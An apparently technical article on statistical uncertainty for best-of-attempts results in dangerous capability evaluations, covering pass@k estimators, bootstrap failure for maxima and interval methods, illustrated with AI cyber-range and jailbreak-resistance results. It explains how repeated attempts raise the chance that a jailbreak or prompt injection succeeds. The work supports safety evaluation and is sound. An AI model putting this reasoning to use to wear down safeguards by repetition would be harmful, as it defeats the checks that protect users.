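# Uncertainty estimates for best-of-attempts results in dangerous capability evaluations

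## Best-of-attempts results and the quantities behind them

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something harmful, such as breaking into a company network or giving working help with a weapon. A model's behavior usually varies between runs, so evaluators run it on each task several times. They often report the best run, or count a task as solved if any run solved it, reasoning that an attacker can also keep trying and needs to succeed only once. The best result carries statistical uncertainty, because another batch of runs would have produced a somewhat different one. The usual error bars describe averages and can be badly wrong for a best result. To get better ones, evaluators first need to decide what the best result is supposed to estimate, because they use it to estimate several different things.

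On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network (a "cyber range") that a model has to break into without human help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved the range in every completed run, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026).

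The "five hours" in Constantin's headline, unlike "12 out of 12", describes a single run. It was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage. The median time was 15.4 hours, about three times as long, and the median cost was $168. The fastest time also depends on how many runs AISI did. If AISI had stopped after three runs, there is a three in four chance that it would not have seen the fastest one. The median would also have varied with the number of runs, but with no tendency to fall as AISI did more.

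In April 2026 AISI had used an easier range, The Last Ones, which breaks an attack on a weakly defended network into 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives three statistics for the same ten attempts by Anthropic's model. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of the 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The chart of progress also has a shaded band from the worst run to the best. This band shows the spread of the observed runs and is not an error bar, so more runs can widen it but not narrow it.

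Companies mix statistics in the same way. Irregular, a firm that tests the offensive cyber skills of new models, gave GPT-6 Astra ten long attack scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59%, with 9 of the 10 scenarios solved at least once. Both figures correctly describe the same runs. Irregular did not state there how many attempts the model made at each scenario, so "at least once" is hard to interpret. Solving nine scenarios within three tries each is a much stronger result than solving nine within fifty. OpenAI did state the number of attempts for SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering benchmark. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four, compared with 55.9% and 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

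OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports the share of a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model past its refusals) that the model refused, with 95% confidence intervals. For attackers who adjust their approach over several turns, it uses a stricter measure, which counts the model as safe only if it avoids unsafe help in all n attempts the attacker is allowed. The share of cases counted as safe is therefore one minus the attacker's best-of-n success rate.

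### Attempts, elicitation and graders

An attempt is one run of the model on one task, ending in a success, a failure or a score. Throughout, n is the number of attempts the evaluators ran on a task, and k is the number of attempts the claim is about. n and k can differ. For example, ten attempts may support a claim about three attempts, or someone may want to use them for a claim about a thousand.

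Attempts are easy to miscount when a model can submit several answers in one run. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran each model five times per task and let it submit up to 999 answers per run. In one version of the test, the model learned after each submission whether it was right, and the run ended at the first correct answer. Each task there has five attempts, because only a new run starts from scratch. This matters because nearly every formula below assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the chances of the next. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) state this assumption in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* and note that it excludes methods in which the model or the attacker learns from earlier failures.

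When attempts are independent and the setup is fixed, each task has a single-attempt success probability, p, which is the chance that one fresh attempt succeeds. Nobody can observe p directly, because it is the share of attempts that would succeed over a very large number of them. Language models choose their words partly at random, so it is normal for p to be strictly between 0 and 1, even with the randomness turned down. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software tasks. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in overall score, and differences persisted at "temperature 0", which in theory makes a model deterministic.

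Elicitation means the prompts, tools, scaffolding (the software that lets a model act in steps) and extra training that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. It is part of the fixed setup, so p describes a model together with its elicitation. McFadyen and colleagues found large gains on several benchmarks, including in cybersecurity, when they raised the budget of tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) well above the usual one. AISI ran The Last Ones with 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving when the budget ran out. With a smaller budget, AISI's "3 out of 10" might have been lower for the same model and range.

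The grader is whatever decides the outcome of an attempt. In the benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues used, it could be a program running unit tests, a check that the model had captured a hidden "flag" inside the target system, a checklist of milestones, or another language model acting as judge. A grader that wrongly passes one attempt in a hundred has little effect on an average, but it can make a task count as "solved at least once" when no attempt solved it.

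### Intervals, coverage and the bootstrap

Three successes in ten attempts suggest that p is about 30%, but a p of 15% or 50% could easily have produced the same count. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range computed from the data. One standard method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, directly uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of successes in n independent attempts. For 3 successes out of 10, its 95% interval runs from 7% to 65%. That is very wide, even though ten attempts is fairly many for a long cyber range by current standards.

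The "95%" describes the method, not the particular interval. If we repeated the whole evaluation many times, with ten new attempts each time, and computed an interval from each repetition, coverage would be the share of those intervals that contained the true value. A valid 95% method has coverage of at least 95%, whatever the true value is. Clopper-Pearson intervals always meet this standard but are often wider than necessary.

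Many methods for computing 95% confidence intervals produce intervals that contain the true value less than 95% of the time. The textbook interval for a success rate is r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the observed rate and n is the number of runs. For GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs, r is 1 and the square root is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if twelve runs had established perfect reliability. If the true success rate p were 90%, twelve straight successes would still happen 28% of the time, and the interval would miss p each time. Other results can also produce intervals that miss p, so the method's coverage for p = 90% and n = 12 is about 71%. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the same result is 74% to 100%, which is much more believable for twelve runs.

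The bootstrap is a general-purpose method that estimates uncertainty by computation instead of a formula. Suppose ten attempts produced three successes and seven failures. A computer draws one of the ten results at random, puts it back, and repeats until it has made ten draws. Some results will be drawn more than once and others not at all, so the new set might contain two successes, or five. The computer creates several thousand sets this way and calculates the success rate of each. The range that holds the middle 95% of these rates is the uncertainty estimate, which here is roughly 0% to 60%. The method uses the observed attempts as a substitute for the unknown population of all possible attempts. This works well for the average of a decent number of observations, but not for a best score, because no redrawn set can contain a score higher than the best one observed.

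### Six meanings of "best of n"

Let X be the score of one attempt and F(x) the probability that one attempt scores x or less. For a pass/fail task, X is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

| Quantity | Formula | Example | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best observed score | max(X₁, …, Xₙ) | The best of ten past runs completed 32 steps: 32 | Nothing; the runs are over |
| Best-of-k score | Chance that it is x or less: F(x)^k. Median: the smallest x with F(x)^k ≥ 1/2. Mean, for whole-number scores from 0 to L: the sum of 1 − F(x)^k over x = 0, …, L − 1 | Attempts reach step 10 (70% of the time) or step 32 (30%). Best of two: median 32, mean 21.2 | The k fresh attempts |
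| pass@k, one task | 1 − (1 − p)^k | p = 0.3, k = 3: 0.66 | The k fresh attempts |
| pass@k, averaged over T tasks | (1/T) × the sum of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k over the tasks | Two tasks with p = 0.5 and p = 0, k = 4: 0.47 | Attempts, and also tasks if the set is a sample from a larger pool |
| Highest score the setup could ever produce | The smallest x with F(x) = 1 | A pass/fail task with p = one in a million: 1, a success | Nothing in the quantity itself; only the attempts used to learn about it |
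| Best result over all elicitation strategies | The maximum of q(s) over strategies s, where q is any quantity above except the best observed score | p = 0.1 with a plain prompt and 0.4 with better tools, no other strategies: 0.4 | The strategies, and the attempts made under each |

The best observed score needs no error bar as a record of what happened. GPT-6.2 Astra finished one run in 5 hours 18 minutes, and further testing will not change that. (The best time is the lowest value, so the same reasoning applies with the direction reversed.) The score is uncertain only as an estimate of what will happen next time or of the most the model can do.

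The best-of-k score is the highest score in a new set of k independent attempts. It is x or less only if every attempt scores x or less, which has probability F(x)^k, where F(x) is the probability that a single attempt does so. Evaluators have to choose k, and the result can change quickly with it. If Mythos Preview's true chance of finishing The Last Ones was 30%, the best of two attempts would be a complete solve 51% of the time. Its median best-of-two score would then be all 32 steps, although AISI found that the model averaged 22. The mean best-of-two score would be lower than 32, since nearly half of all pairs would contain no complete solve. Evaluators who report "the expected best of k" should state whether it is a mean or a median.

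On a pass/fail task, the mean best-of-k score is the probability of at least one success in k attempts, which is called pass@k. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. In papers where the tasks are harmful requests, the same quantity is called the attack success rate, or ASR@N, with N in place of k.

Large values of k matter because so many people use these systems. Kazdan and colleagues point out that some models handle billions of interactions a day, so a failure too rare to appear in testing can still happen regularly in use. According to the OpenAI system card, GPT-6 Astra resisted one kind of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads) 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23% for an earlier model. That is the rate for a single attempt (k = 1). If every attack had the same independent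 0.21% chance of working, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 330 attempts. Real attacks differ in strength and real attackers learn, so 330 is only an illustration.

An average pass@k cannot be calculated from an average p alone, as the SRE-Bench results show. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt. If each task had a p of 0.559, four independent attempts would solve 1 − 0.441⁴, or 96%, of them. OpenAI reported 68.7%. The likely explanation is that the model solves many tasks almost every time and others almost never, so retrying helps little with either kind. The average may also describe either these particular tasks or a wider class from which they were drawn. In the second case, a different draw would have changed the result even with unlimited attempts on each task.

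A best-of-attempts result also depends on whether the best is chosen before or after averaging over tasks. In one setup, Bjarnason and colleagues ran the coding agent DeepSWE-preview ten times over the whole benchmark. Its average score was 34.4%, its best single run scored 37.0%, and it solved 52.9% of tasks within five attempts. The last two figures are both fair summaries of those runs. The 52.9% is much higher, despite allowing fewer attempts, because it counts the best attempt at each task separately, while the 37.0% includes all the results of one run, good and bad. No single run solved 52.9% of the tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues also report that the agent solved 15.5% of tasks in all five of five attempts, which is closer to what a user who needs reliability would want to know.

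The highest score a setup could ever produce, which sounds like what people mean by a capability ceiling, is almost useless for pass/fail tasks. As k grows, pass@k approaches 1 for any p above zero, so a task the model would solve once in a billion attempts gets the same value as one it solves nine times in ten. The ceiling is more informative for graded scores, but it may depend on events so rare that no feasible number of attempts would produce one.

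Safety decisions most often depend on the maximum over elicitation strategies, because a determined attacker will look for the setup that works best. This maximum differs from the others because running one setup more often improves the estimate for that setup but gives no information about untried ones. The set of strategies also has no agreed boundary, because people keep inventing new ones. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple, general techniques, and they describe their results as a lower bound on what such methods can elicit. Picking the best of several strategies after only a few runs of each also biases the estimate upward, because the top score partly reflects luck.

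### Lower limits and upper limits

A claim that a model can do something goes wrong if the evaluators have overestimated the model, so the claim needs support from a lower limit, a value that the true quantity very probably exceeds. The method for calculating a one-sided 95% lower limit gives a value at or below the truth in at least 95% of repeated evaluations, with the whole 5% allowance for error assigned to overestimates. For GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy the limit is about 78%, because a model with p = 0.78 would win twelve times out of twelve in roughly one evaluation in twenty. For Mythos Preview's 3 out of 10 the limit is about 9%. Both results support the claim that the model can do the task, but at very different levels of reliability.

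One success is enough to show that success is possible, provided the grader was right. Without any statistics, the best observed score is a lower limit on the highest score the setup could produce, and so on the highest score achievable with any strategy. It is not a lower limit on pass@k or on the typical best-of-k score, because a success seen once in a hundred runs may not recur in the next hundred. In April, AISI claimed only a lower limit when it wrote that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

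A claim that a model cannot do something needs an upper limit, which is much harder to get than a lower one. If a model fails all ten of ten attempts, the one-sided 95% upper limit on p is 26%. Even a p of 5% would produce ten straight failures 60% of the time, and an attacker with a hundred independent attempts at that p would succeed at least once with probability 99.4%. The best observed score cannot serve as an upper limit because it is never higher than the ceiling it would have to bound. A safety claim about refusals likewise needs an upper limit, in this case on the attacker's success rate. After publication, OpenAI added a similar warning to the alignment section of its system card, stating that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

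Poor elicitation makes the asymmetry worse. If the evaluators used a weak prompt or a small token budget, a lower limit is still true for the best strategy, though cautious, but an upper limit may be false. When Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's range for industrial control systems, AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the range. A thousand more failed attempts with the same setup would have lowered the upper limit on that setup's p to a fraction of a percent, but would have added little evidence about the model's ability to attack industrial systems.

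## Why ordinary intervals fail for a maximum, and when they work

The bootstrap fails for a best score because no redrawn set can beat the best score observed. Evaluators usually want to know about higher scores, such as how high the setup could go or what another fifty attempts would produce. The textbook interval fails when every attempt has the same outcome. Both methods still work for some best-of-attempts results under conditions that are fairly easy to check.

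### Scores with an unknown ceiling

The classic counterexample comes from *Some asymptotic theory for the bootstrap* (Bickel and Freedman, 1981), and *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (Horowitz, 2018) gives a simplified version. Suppose that scores are spread evenly between 0 and an unknown ceiling θ. Evaluators run n attempts and use the best score, M, as their estimate of θ. M is always below θ, but by an unknown amount.

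The gap exceeds g only if all n scores are more than g below the ceiling. One score is that low with probability 1 − g/θ, so for n independent attempts

P(θ − M > g) = (1 − g/θ)^n.

The lecture notes *Counterexamples to the Bootstrap* set g = zθ/n, which turns the right-hand side into (1 − z/n)^n. As n grows, this approaches e^(−z), so the gap multiplied by n/θ approximately follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, a smooth curve with its peak at zero and a long tail. With a ceiling of 100 and 50 attempts, the gap averages about 2 points. It exceeds 2 points 36% of the time and 6 points 4.5% of the time.

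The bootstrap should reproduce this distribution. It treats the observed scores as the whole population, so M stands in for the ceiling, and the best score in each redrawn set stands in for M. Each draw misses the best attempt with probability 1 − 1/n, and all n draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/n)^n. The best redrawn score is therefore exactly M, and the bootstrap gap exactly zero, with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n. That is 64% for 50 attempts, and it approaches 1 − 1/e, or 63.2%, as n grows. The real gap is never exactly zero, so the bootstrap does not reproduce its distribution.

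More attempts do not make the bootstrap reliable for a maximum. According to the blog post *When the bootstrap doesn't work* (2017), the second most extreme observation gets about 23% of the bootstrap probability, and the shares fall geometrically after that. Even with a million attempts, the top few scores get nearly all the probability. Statisticians call the bootstrap inconsistent in such a case, meaning that its estimate of the distribution does not approach the true one however much data there is.

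A percentile interval takes the middle 95% of the bootstrap values. Its upper end is M, because far more than 2.5% of the redrawn sets have M as their best score. Its lower end is the fourth-highest score when n is nine or more. The ceiling is above M, so the interval never contains it, and the coverage is zero instead of the nominal 95%.

The same thing would happen with GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve completion times on Zero Energy, where lower is better. A percentile bootstrap interval for the fastest possible time would extend from the fastest observed time, 5 hours 18 minutes, to the fourth-fastest, so it would exclude any new record. If the runs are independent and ties are negligible, any of thirteen runs is equally likely to be the fastest, so a thirteenth run would have had a 1 in 13 chance of setting a record. Twelve more runs would have had an even chance of producing one.

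The "basic" bootstrap does better than the percentile interval, but not well enough. Dalitz and Lögler (2024), in *moonboot*, describe it as flipping the bootstrap quantiles around the estimate. Its interval starts at M and extends upward by the distance between M and the fourth-highest score. For evenly spread scores, this interval contains the ceiling exactly 87.5% of the time for every n of nine or more. (The gap between M and the ceiling follows the same distribution as each of the three gaps between the top four scores. The interval misses when the first gap is longer than the other three combined, which happens one time in eight.) This coverage is much closer to 95% than the percentile interval's zero, but more attempts don't bring it any closer. The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap often improves intervals for skewed data by choosing different percentiles, but for a ceiling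 it has the same problem as the percentile method, because every percentile of the redrawn maxima is at or below M.

The failure does not depend on scores being spread evenly, which real scores rarely are. *Resampling Fewer Than n Observations* (Bickel, Gotze and van Zwet, 1997) shows that the bootstrap fails for the endpoint of any distribution with a continuous, positive density there, and for the maximum when scores have no upper limit. In the endpoint case, the bootstrap probability of a large gap depends on how many observed scores lie close to the best one, whereas the true probability is fixed. The bootstrap probability of a gap larger than a given small distance is about 37% if only the best score lies within that distance, 14% if two scores do, and 5% if three do. Two teams that tested the same model equally thoroughly could therefore get quite different error bars because their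 top few scores were spaced differently.

The sample maximum can still be a precise estimate. Dalitz and Lögler calculate its variance for scores spread evenly up to a ceiling θ as θ²n/((n + 2)(n + 1)²), so its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the error of an average shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. With 100 attempts and a ceiling of 100, the maximum has a standard deviation of about 1 point and the average one of about 3. The problem is the shape of the maximum's distribution, which never becomes normal. For averages, Horowitz cites a theorem by Mammen that the bootstrap correctly estimates the distribution of a suitably scaled average in large samples if and only if that distribution approaches a normal one.

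Valid intervals for a ceiling do exist. If evaluators knew that scores were evenly spread between 0 and the ceiling θ, the best score M would be below 0.942θ in only 5% of evaluations with 50 attempts, so M/0.942, about 6% above the best score, would be a valid 95% upper limit. The ordinary bootstrap does not use any such information about the distribution's shape near its end. Loh (1984), in *Estimating an Endpoint of a Distribution with Resampling Methods*, replied to Bickel and Freedman by constructing resampling intervals that are valid in large samples in some situations. Later statisticians repaired the method more generally by drawing far fewer than n observations in each resample.

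### The expected best of k attempts

Evaluators more often ask about the best of k attempts than about a ceiling, and this question looks easier when k is no larger than n. Machine-learning researchers have studied it in the context of choosing settings for training a neural network, such as the learning rate. They commonly try many random choices and keep the best. *Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) proposed reporting the expected best score for each number of tries, which is the mean best-of-k score if each training run counts as an attempt.

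They estimate the expected maximum of k draws by using the observed scores in place of the unknown distribution. Sort the scores from lowest to highest as x₁, …, xₙ. A random draw from them is among the lowest j with probability j/n, and k independent draws are all among the lowest j with probability (j/n)^k. The highest draw is therefore xⱼ with probability (j/n)^k − ((j − 1)/n)^k, and the estimate is the sum over j of xⱼ × [(j/n)^k − ((j − 1)/n)^k].

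*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that the plug-in estimate is too low on average whenever k is more than 1 and scores vary. The paper compares it with an estimate that averages the best scores from every possible group of k different attempts. This second estimate is unbiased because each group is a set of k independent attempts. The plug-in estimate also includes groups in which the same attempt appears more than once, and these groups have fewer chances to contain a high score.

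For example, suppose three attempts score 10, 20 and 30, and k is 2. The three pairs of different attempts have best scores of 20, 30 and 30, which average 26.7. The plug-in estimate also pairs each attempt with itself, so it averages over nine ordered pairs and comes to 24.4.

The general proof compares the weight that the two estimates give to the lowest j scores. For the unbiased one it is the share of groups that lie entirely among those scores, which is

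(j/n) × ((j − 1)/(n − 1)) × … × ((j − k + 1)/(n − k + 1)).

For the plug-in estimate, it is (j/n)^k. When j is less than n, every factor after the first in the long product is smaller than j/n, so the plug-in estimate always gives more weight to low scores. The difference is small when n is much larger than k and largest when k is close to n.

This bias matters for safety because it makes a model look less capable than it is. It can also reverse the ranking of two models. Tang and colleagues compared an LSTM text classifier with another kind whose results varied less. The LSTM did better when given enough runs. But with samples of 25 runs, the average plug-in estimate for the best of 20 to 25 runs ranked the other classifier higher, although the LSTM was truly better.

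They then tested the bootstrap intervals. To have a known right answer, they fitted a smooth distribution to the results of between 84 and 152 real training runs for each of four networks, and treated each fitted distribution as the truth. For every k from 1 to 50, they drew 1,000 samples of 50 scores and used 5,000 bootstrap resamples of each sample to compute a 95% percentile interval for the expected best of k. The intervals should have contained the true value about 95% of the time, but coverage fell quickly as k rose and was about 70% by k = 20.

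So the intervals already missed the true value about 30% of the time when k was only two-fifths of n. A second theorem by Tang and colleagues helps explain why. Under the plug-in distribution, the best of k attempts cannot be higher than the best score already observed. For scores without ties, the true chance that the best of k new attempts beats the best of n old ones is k/(n + k). After 50 attempts, 20 new ones have a 29% chance of setting a record and 50 new ones have a 50% chance, but the bootstrap estimates both chances as zero.

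The simulation was flawed because its smooth distribution for the LSTM included F1 scores from −0.18 to 1.08, although F1 can only be between 0 and 1. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) repeated the test for the two document classifiers with a smoothing method that keeps scores within these limits. It ran 4,096 rounds, each with a new sample of 50 scores and 4,096 resamples. Coverage was close to 95% for small k but fell sharply as k grew, as it had for Tang and colleagues.

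Lourie and colleagues also bootstrapped the unbiased estimate, and its coverage fell sharply too, so removing the bias is not enough. When k equals n, only one group of n different attempts exists, so the unbiased estimate is the best observed score. Bootstrapping it means bootstrapping a maximum, which brings back the 63% problem in full. When k is a little below n, the estimate still depends mostly on the top few scores.

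An estimate without a trustworthy interval can mislead badly. In one sample of 25 runs, Lourie and colleagues found that the LSTM overtook its rival after 20 tries by the plug-in estimate and after 13 by the unbiased one. In another sample of 25 from the same distributions, it never did by either estimate. The results differed much more between samples than between formulas. Lourie and colleagues then developed confidence bands that remain valid where the bootstrap fails.

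### When every attempt has the same outcome

Dangerous capability evaluations often end with no successes. The textbook interval then runs from 0% to 0%, just as it ran from 100% to 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs. The bootstrap also gives 0% to 0%, because resampling ten failures can only produce failures.

The error can be very large for a claim about many attempts. If p is 1%, there is a 90% chance that ten attempts all fail. The evaluators would then estimate pass@100 as zero, with no apparent uncertainty, although its true value is 63%.

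With only a few successes or only a few failures, the interval is not much more reliable than with none. It has some width, but its position and width both depend heavily on whether one more attempt happened to succeed.

Better interval formulas exist for a single success rate, but none of them can make ten failures informative about a hundred attempts. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), which presents software for large-scale evaluations, uses the Wilson interval because it works better for rates near 0 and 1. For no successes in ten attempts, the 95% Wilson interval is 0% to 28%. According to the literature review in *Don't Pass@k* (2025), work on uncertainty in language-model evaluation is converging on intervals designed for small samples.

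### When ordinary methods are sound

Ordinary methods can still work for some best-of-attempts results. On a single pass/fail task, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability that one attempt succeeds. Evaluators can estimate p by the share of attempts that succeed, which is an average, and ordinary methods handle averages well. Because pass@k is a smooth function of p, an accurate enough estimate of p also gives an accurate estimate of pass@k.

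The usual way to carry the error over is to multiply it by the slope of the curve. A small error in p changes pass@k by about k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. The standard error of the success rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), so the standard error of pass@k is approximately

k(1 − p)^(k−1) × √(p(1 − p)/n),

with the observed rate in place of p. Statisticians call this the delta method. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95% interval.

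Suppose 60 of 200 attempts at a task succeed, and the evaluation reports pass@3, the chance of at least one success in three attempts. The estimated success rate p is 0.3, so pass@3 is 66%. The slope of pass@3 with respect to p is 3 × 0.7² = 1.47 and the standard error of p is 0.032, so the standard error of pass@3 is 0.048. The 95% interval runs from about 56% to 75%. If the true p is 0.3, intervals computed this way contain the true pass@3 about 95% of the time, and the bootstrap would give nearly the same interval.

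The calculation treats the curve as a straight line over the plausible values of p. Here the slope changes by only about 9% if p moves up or down by one standard error, so the approximation is good. It becomes poor when k is large, because the curve then rises steeply from zero and flattens out quickly. With 200 attempts again, but p = 1% and k = 100, the slope about doubles if p is one standard error lower and about halves if it is one standard error higher. Also, 13% of evaluations produce no successes and so give a zero-width interval. Coverage, calculated over all possible outcomes, is about 81%. Having twice as many attempts as k is not enough here because the expected number of successes is only two.

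With ten attempts instead of 200, the straight-line approximation fails even in the first example. Three successes give the same 66% estimate for pass@3, but the interval runs from 24% to 107%. An upper end above 100% is a useful sign of this failure.

*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends that n be at least two to four times k, and supports this with worst-case margins of error for several benchmarks. On a benchmark of 974 problems, the margins were 1.4 and 2.0 percentage points in two settings. But those margins are for an average over all 974 problems, in which most of the random error cancels. For a single problem, the worst-case margins would be √974, or about 31, times larger, which is roughly 44 and 62 points. An n of two to four times k is therefore adequate for a large benchmark but nearly useless for one long cyber range.

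For a single task, the approximate standard error of pass@k is largest when p is about 1/(2k), where it is about 0.43 × √(k/n). Guaranteeing a 95% margin of 10 points for any p therefore requires n to be about 70 times k, or 700 attempts for the best of ten. Far fewer are enough when p is well above 1/k, because pass@k is then close to 1 and hardly changes with p.

Graded scores lead to a similar requirement. A single attempt exceeds the median best-of-k score with probability of about 0.69/k, so that median is a high quantile of the ordinary score distribution. *Extremal Quantile Regression* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji, 2017) explains that estimates of central quantiles approximately follow a normal distribution, while estimates of extreme quantiles follow the skewed distributions of extreme-value theory. Its rule of thumb is that the normal approximation needs about 30 observations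 beyond the quantile, which for the median best-of-k score requires n to be about 43 times k. In the simulations by Tang and colleagues, with n = 50 and k = 20, fewer than two observations would lie beyond that median on average. Those simulations were about the mean best-of-k score, not the median, but both depend on the same few top scores.

When k exceeds n, ordinary methods can fail completely. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) tests a percentile bootstrap that resamples problems, using simulations with 32 to 512 attempts per problem. For average pass@8, the intervals always contained the true value even in the worst simulated case, so they were wider than a 95% interval needs to be. For pass@1024, no interval contained the true value in the worst case. More attempts per problem made poor coverage less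 common but did not eliminate it.

The ordinary methods are worth keeping for results that meet their conditions, because more robust methods can perform worse there. Dalitz and Lögler found that, for a simple average, resampling fewer than n observations did worse than the ordinary bootstrap unless the sample was large (about 2,000 or more) and the resample size happened to be well chosen.

### Warning signs

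An ordinary interval for a best-of-attempts result needs replacing, or at least checking by simulation, in any of these situations:

- k is close to n or larger than it. For a best score, coverage can be poor even when k is less than half of n.
- No attempt succeeded, or every attempt did. Fewer than about ten successes or ten failures on a task should also cause concern, especially if k is large.
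- The result is an average over few tasks, or over many tasks that closely resemble one another. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) reports that nominal 95% intervals for pass@16 covered the true value only 85% of the time with 20 groups of five related questions, and 76% with ten groups of ten, even after a correction for the grouping.
- The claim is about the highest score the setup could produce, or many attempts have already reached the top of the scale. In the first case a percentile interval stops at the best observed score. In the second it can shrink to a single point, and the test cannot show how much further the model could have gone.

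## Success within k attempts on one task

Suppose a model makes n attempts at one pass/fail task and c of them succeed. If the attempts are independent, all have the same success probability p, and the evaluators did not choose n based on the results, then c follows a binomial distribution, which is enough to estimate pass@k and calculate a valid interval for it.

These conditions restrict how evaluators run the test. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, note that a new resource limit, answer parser or scorer changes p, so evaluators cannot change them partway through. Each attempt also needs a clean start, and attempts that share information need other methods. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, reset the database before every attempt at their simulated office tasks, because leftover records or cached tool results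 would make pass@k unreliable. On a cyber range, a clean start means rebuilding the network before each attempt.

### The unbiased estimate

The most literal way to measure pass@k is to run k attempts and see whether any succeeds. The result for one task is then either 0 or 1, which is very noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced a better estimate when they tested OpenAI's Codex model on programming problems. They collected 200 attempts per problem, for values of k up to 100, and calculated

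estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is zero if b is larger than a. The n attempts contain C(n, k) sets of k attempts, and C(n − c, k) of those sets contain only failures. The estimate is therefore the share of sets with at least one success. It is the pass/fail version of the average best score over groups of different attempts, which Tang and colleagues studied.

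For example, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones. Ten attempts form 45 pairs, and 21 of these contain only failures. The other 24 contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 24/45, or 53%.

Like that average, the estimate is unbiased even though the sets overlap. The plug-in shortcut, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, is again too low on average and gives 51% for Mythos Preview. Chen and colleagues found that some of this bias remains even when n is more than five times k. In one of their example problems, p was about 0.005, so the true pass@100 was 39%. With 200 attempts, the shortcut would give 33% on average.

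An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate. If only one of the n attempts succeeds (c = 1), that attempt is in a fraction k/n of the sets of k attempts, so the estimate is exactly k/n. For the problem with p = 0.005, 37% of evaluations with 200 attempts would have no successes and give a pass@100 estimate of 0%, and another 37% would have one success and give an estimate of 50%.

### The variance, and why it vanishes at zero successes

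The estimate is one minus the share of sets that contain only failures, so it has the same variance as that share. The share is an average over sets, and the variance of an average is the mean covariance over all pairs of its terms, including each term paired with itself.

Take two sets that have r attempts in common. Together they contain 2k − r different attempts, so both sets consist only of failures with probability (1 − p)^(2k − r). If the sets were independent, that probability would be (1 − p)^(2k), and the covariance is the difference. Two sets chosen at random share exactly r attempts with probability C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k). Adding up over r gives

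Var = Σ from r = 1 to k of [C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)] × [(1 − p)^(2k − r) − (1 − p)^(2k)].

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give this formula for the chance that all k attempts succeed, and note that swapping p and 1 − p gives the formula for pass@k. The formula is exact for any n and any k up to n. For n = 10, k = 2 and p = 0.3, two random pairs of attempts share one attempt with probability 16/45 and both with probability 1/45. The variance of the pass@2 estimate is then 0.042, so its standard error is about 21 percentage points.

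The formula needs the true p, but evaluators usually substitute c/n. This is harmless when c is in the middle of its range. When c = 0, however, 1 − p becomes 1, so every difference in the sum is zero and so is the standard error, which is right only if p is 0. With n = 20, k = 10 and p = 5%, the true standard error is 32 percentage points, but 36% of evaluations would have no successes and therefore give a standard error of zero. Milletarì and Kundu warn about this, and about the same problem when every attempt succeeds.

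Redrawing sets of k from the same runs does not give the right standard error either. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) ran each model eight times on 83 scientific papers containing 91 known errors. For pass@4, they drew four of the eight runs a thousand times and reported the mean and standard deviation, which were 37.8% and 1.8 points for OpenAI's o3. This standard deviation measures how much sets of four differ within the same eight runs, whereas an error bar should show how much the estimate would change with eight new runs. For pass@8, this method would give a standard deviation of zero, since eight runs contain only one set of eight.

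### Transforming a Clopper-Pearson interval

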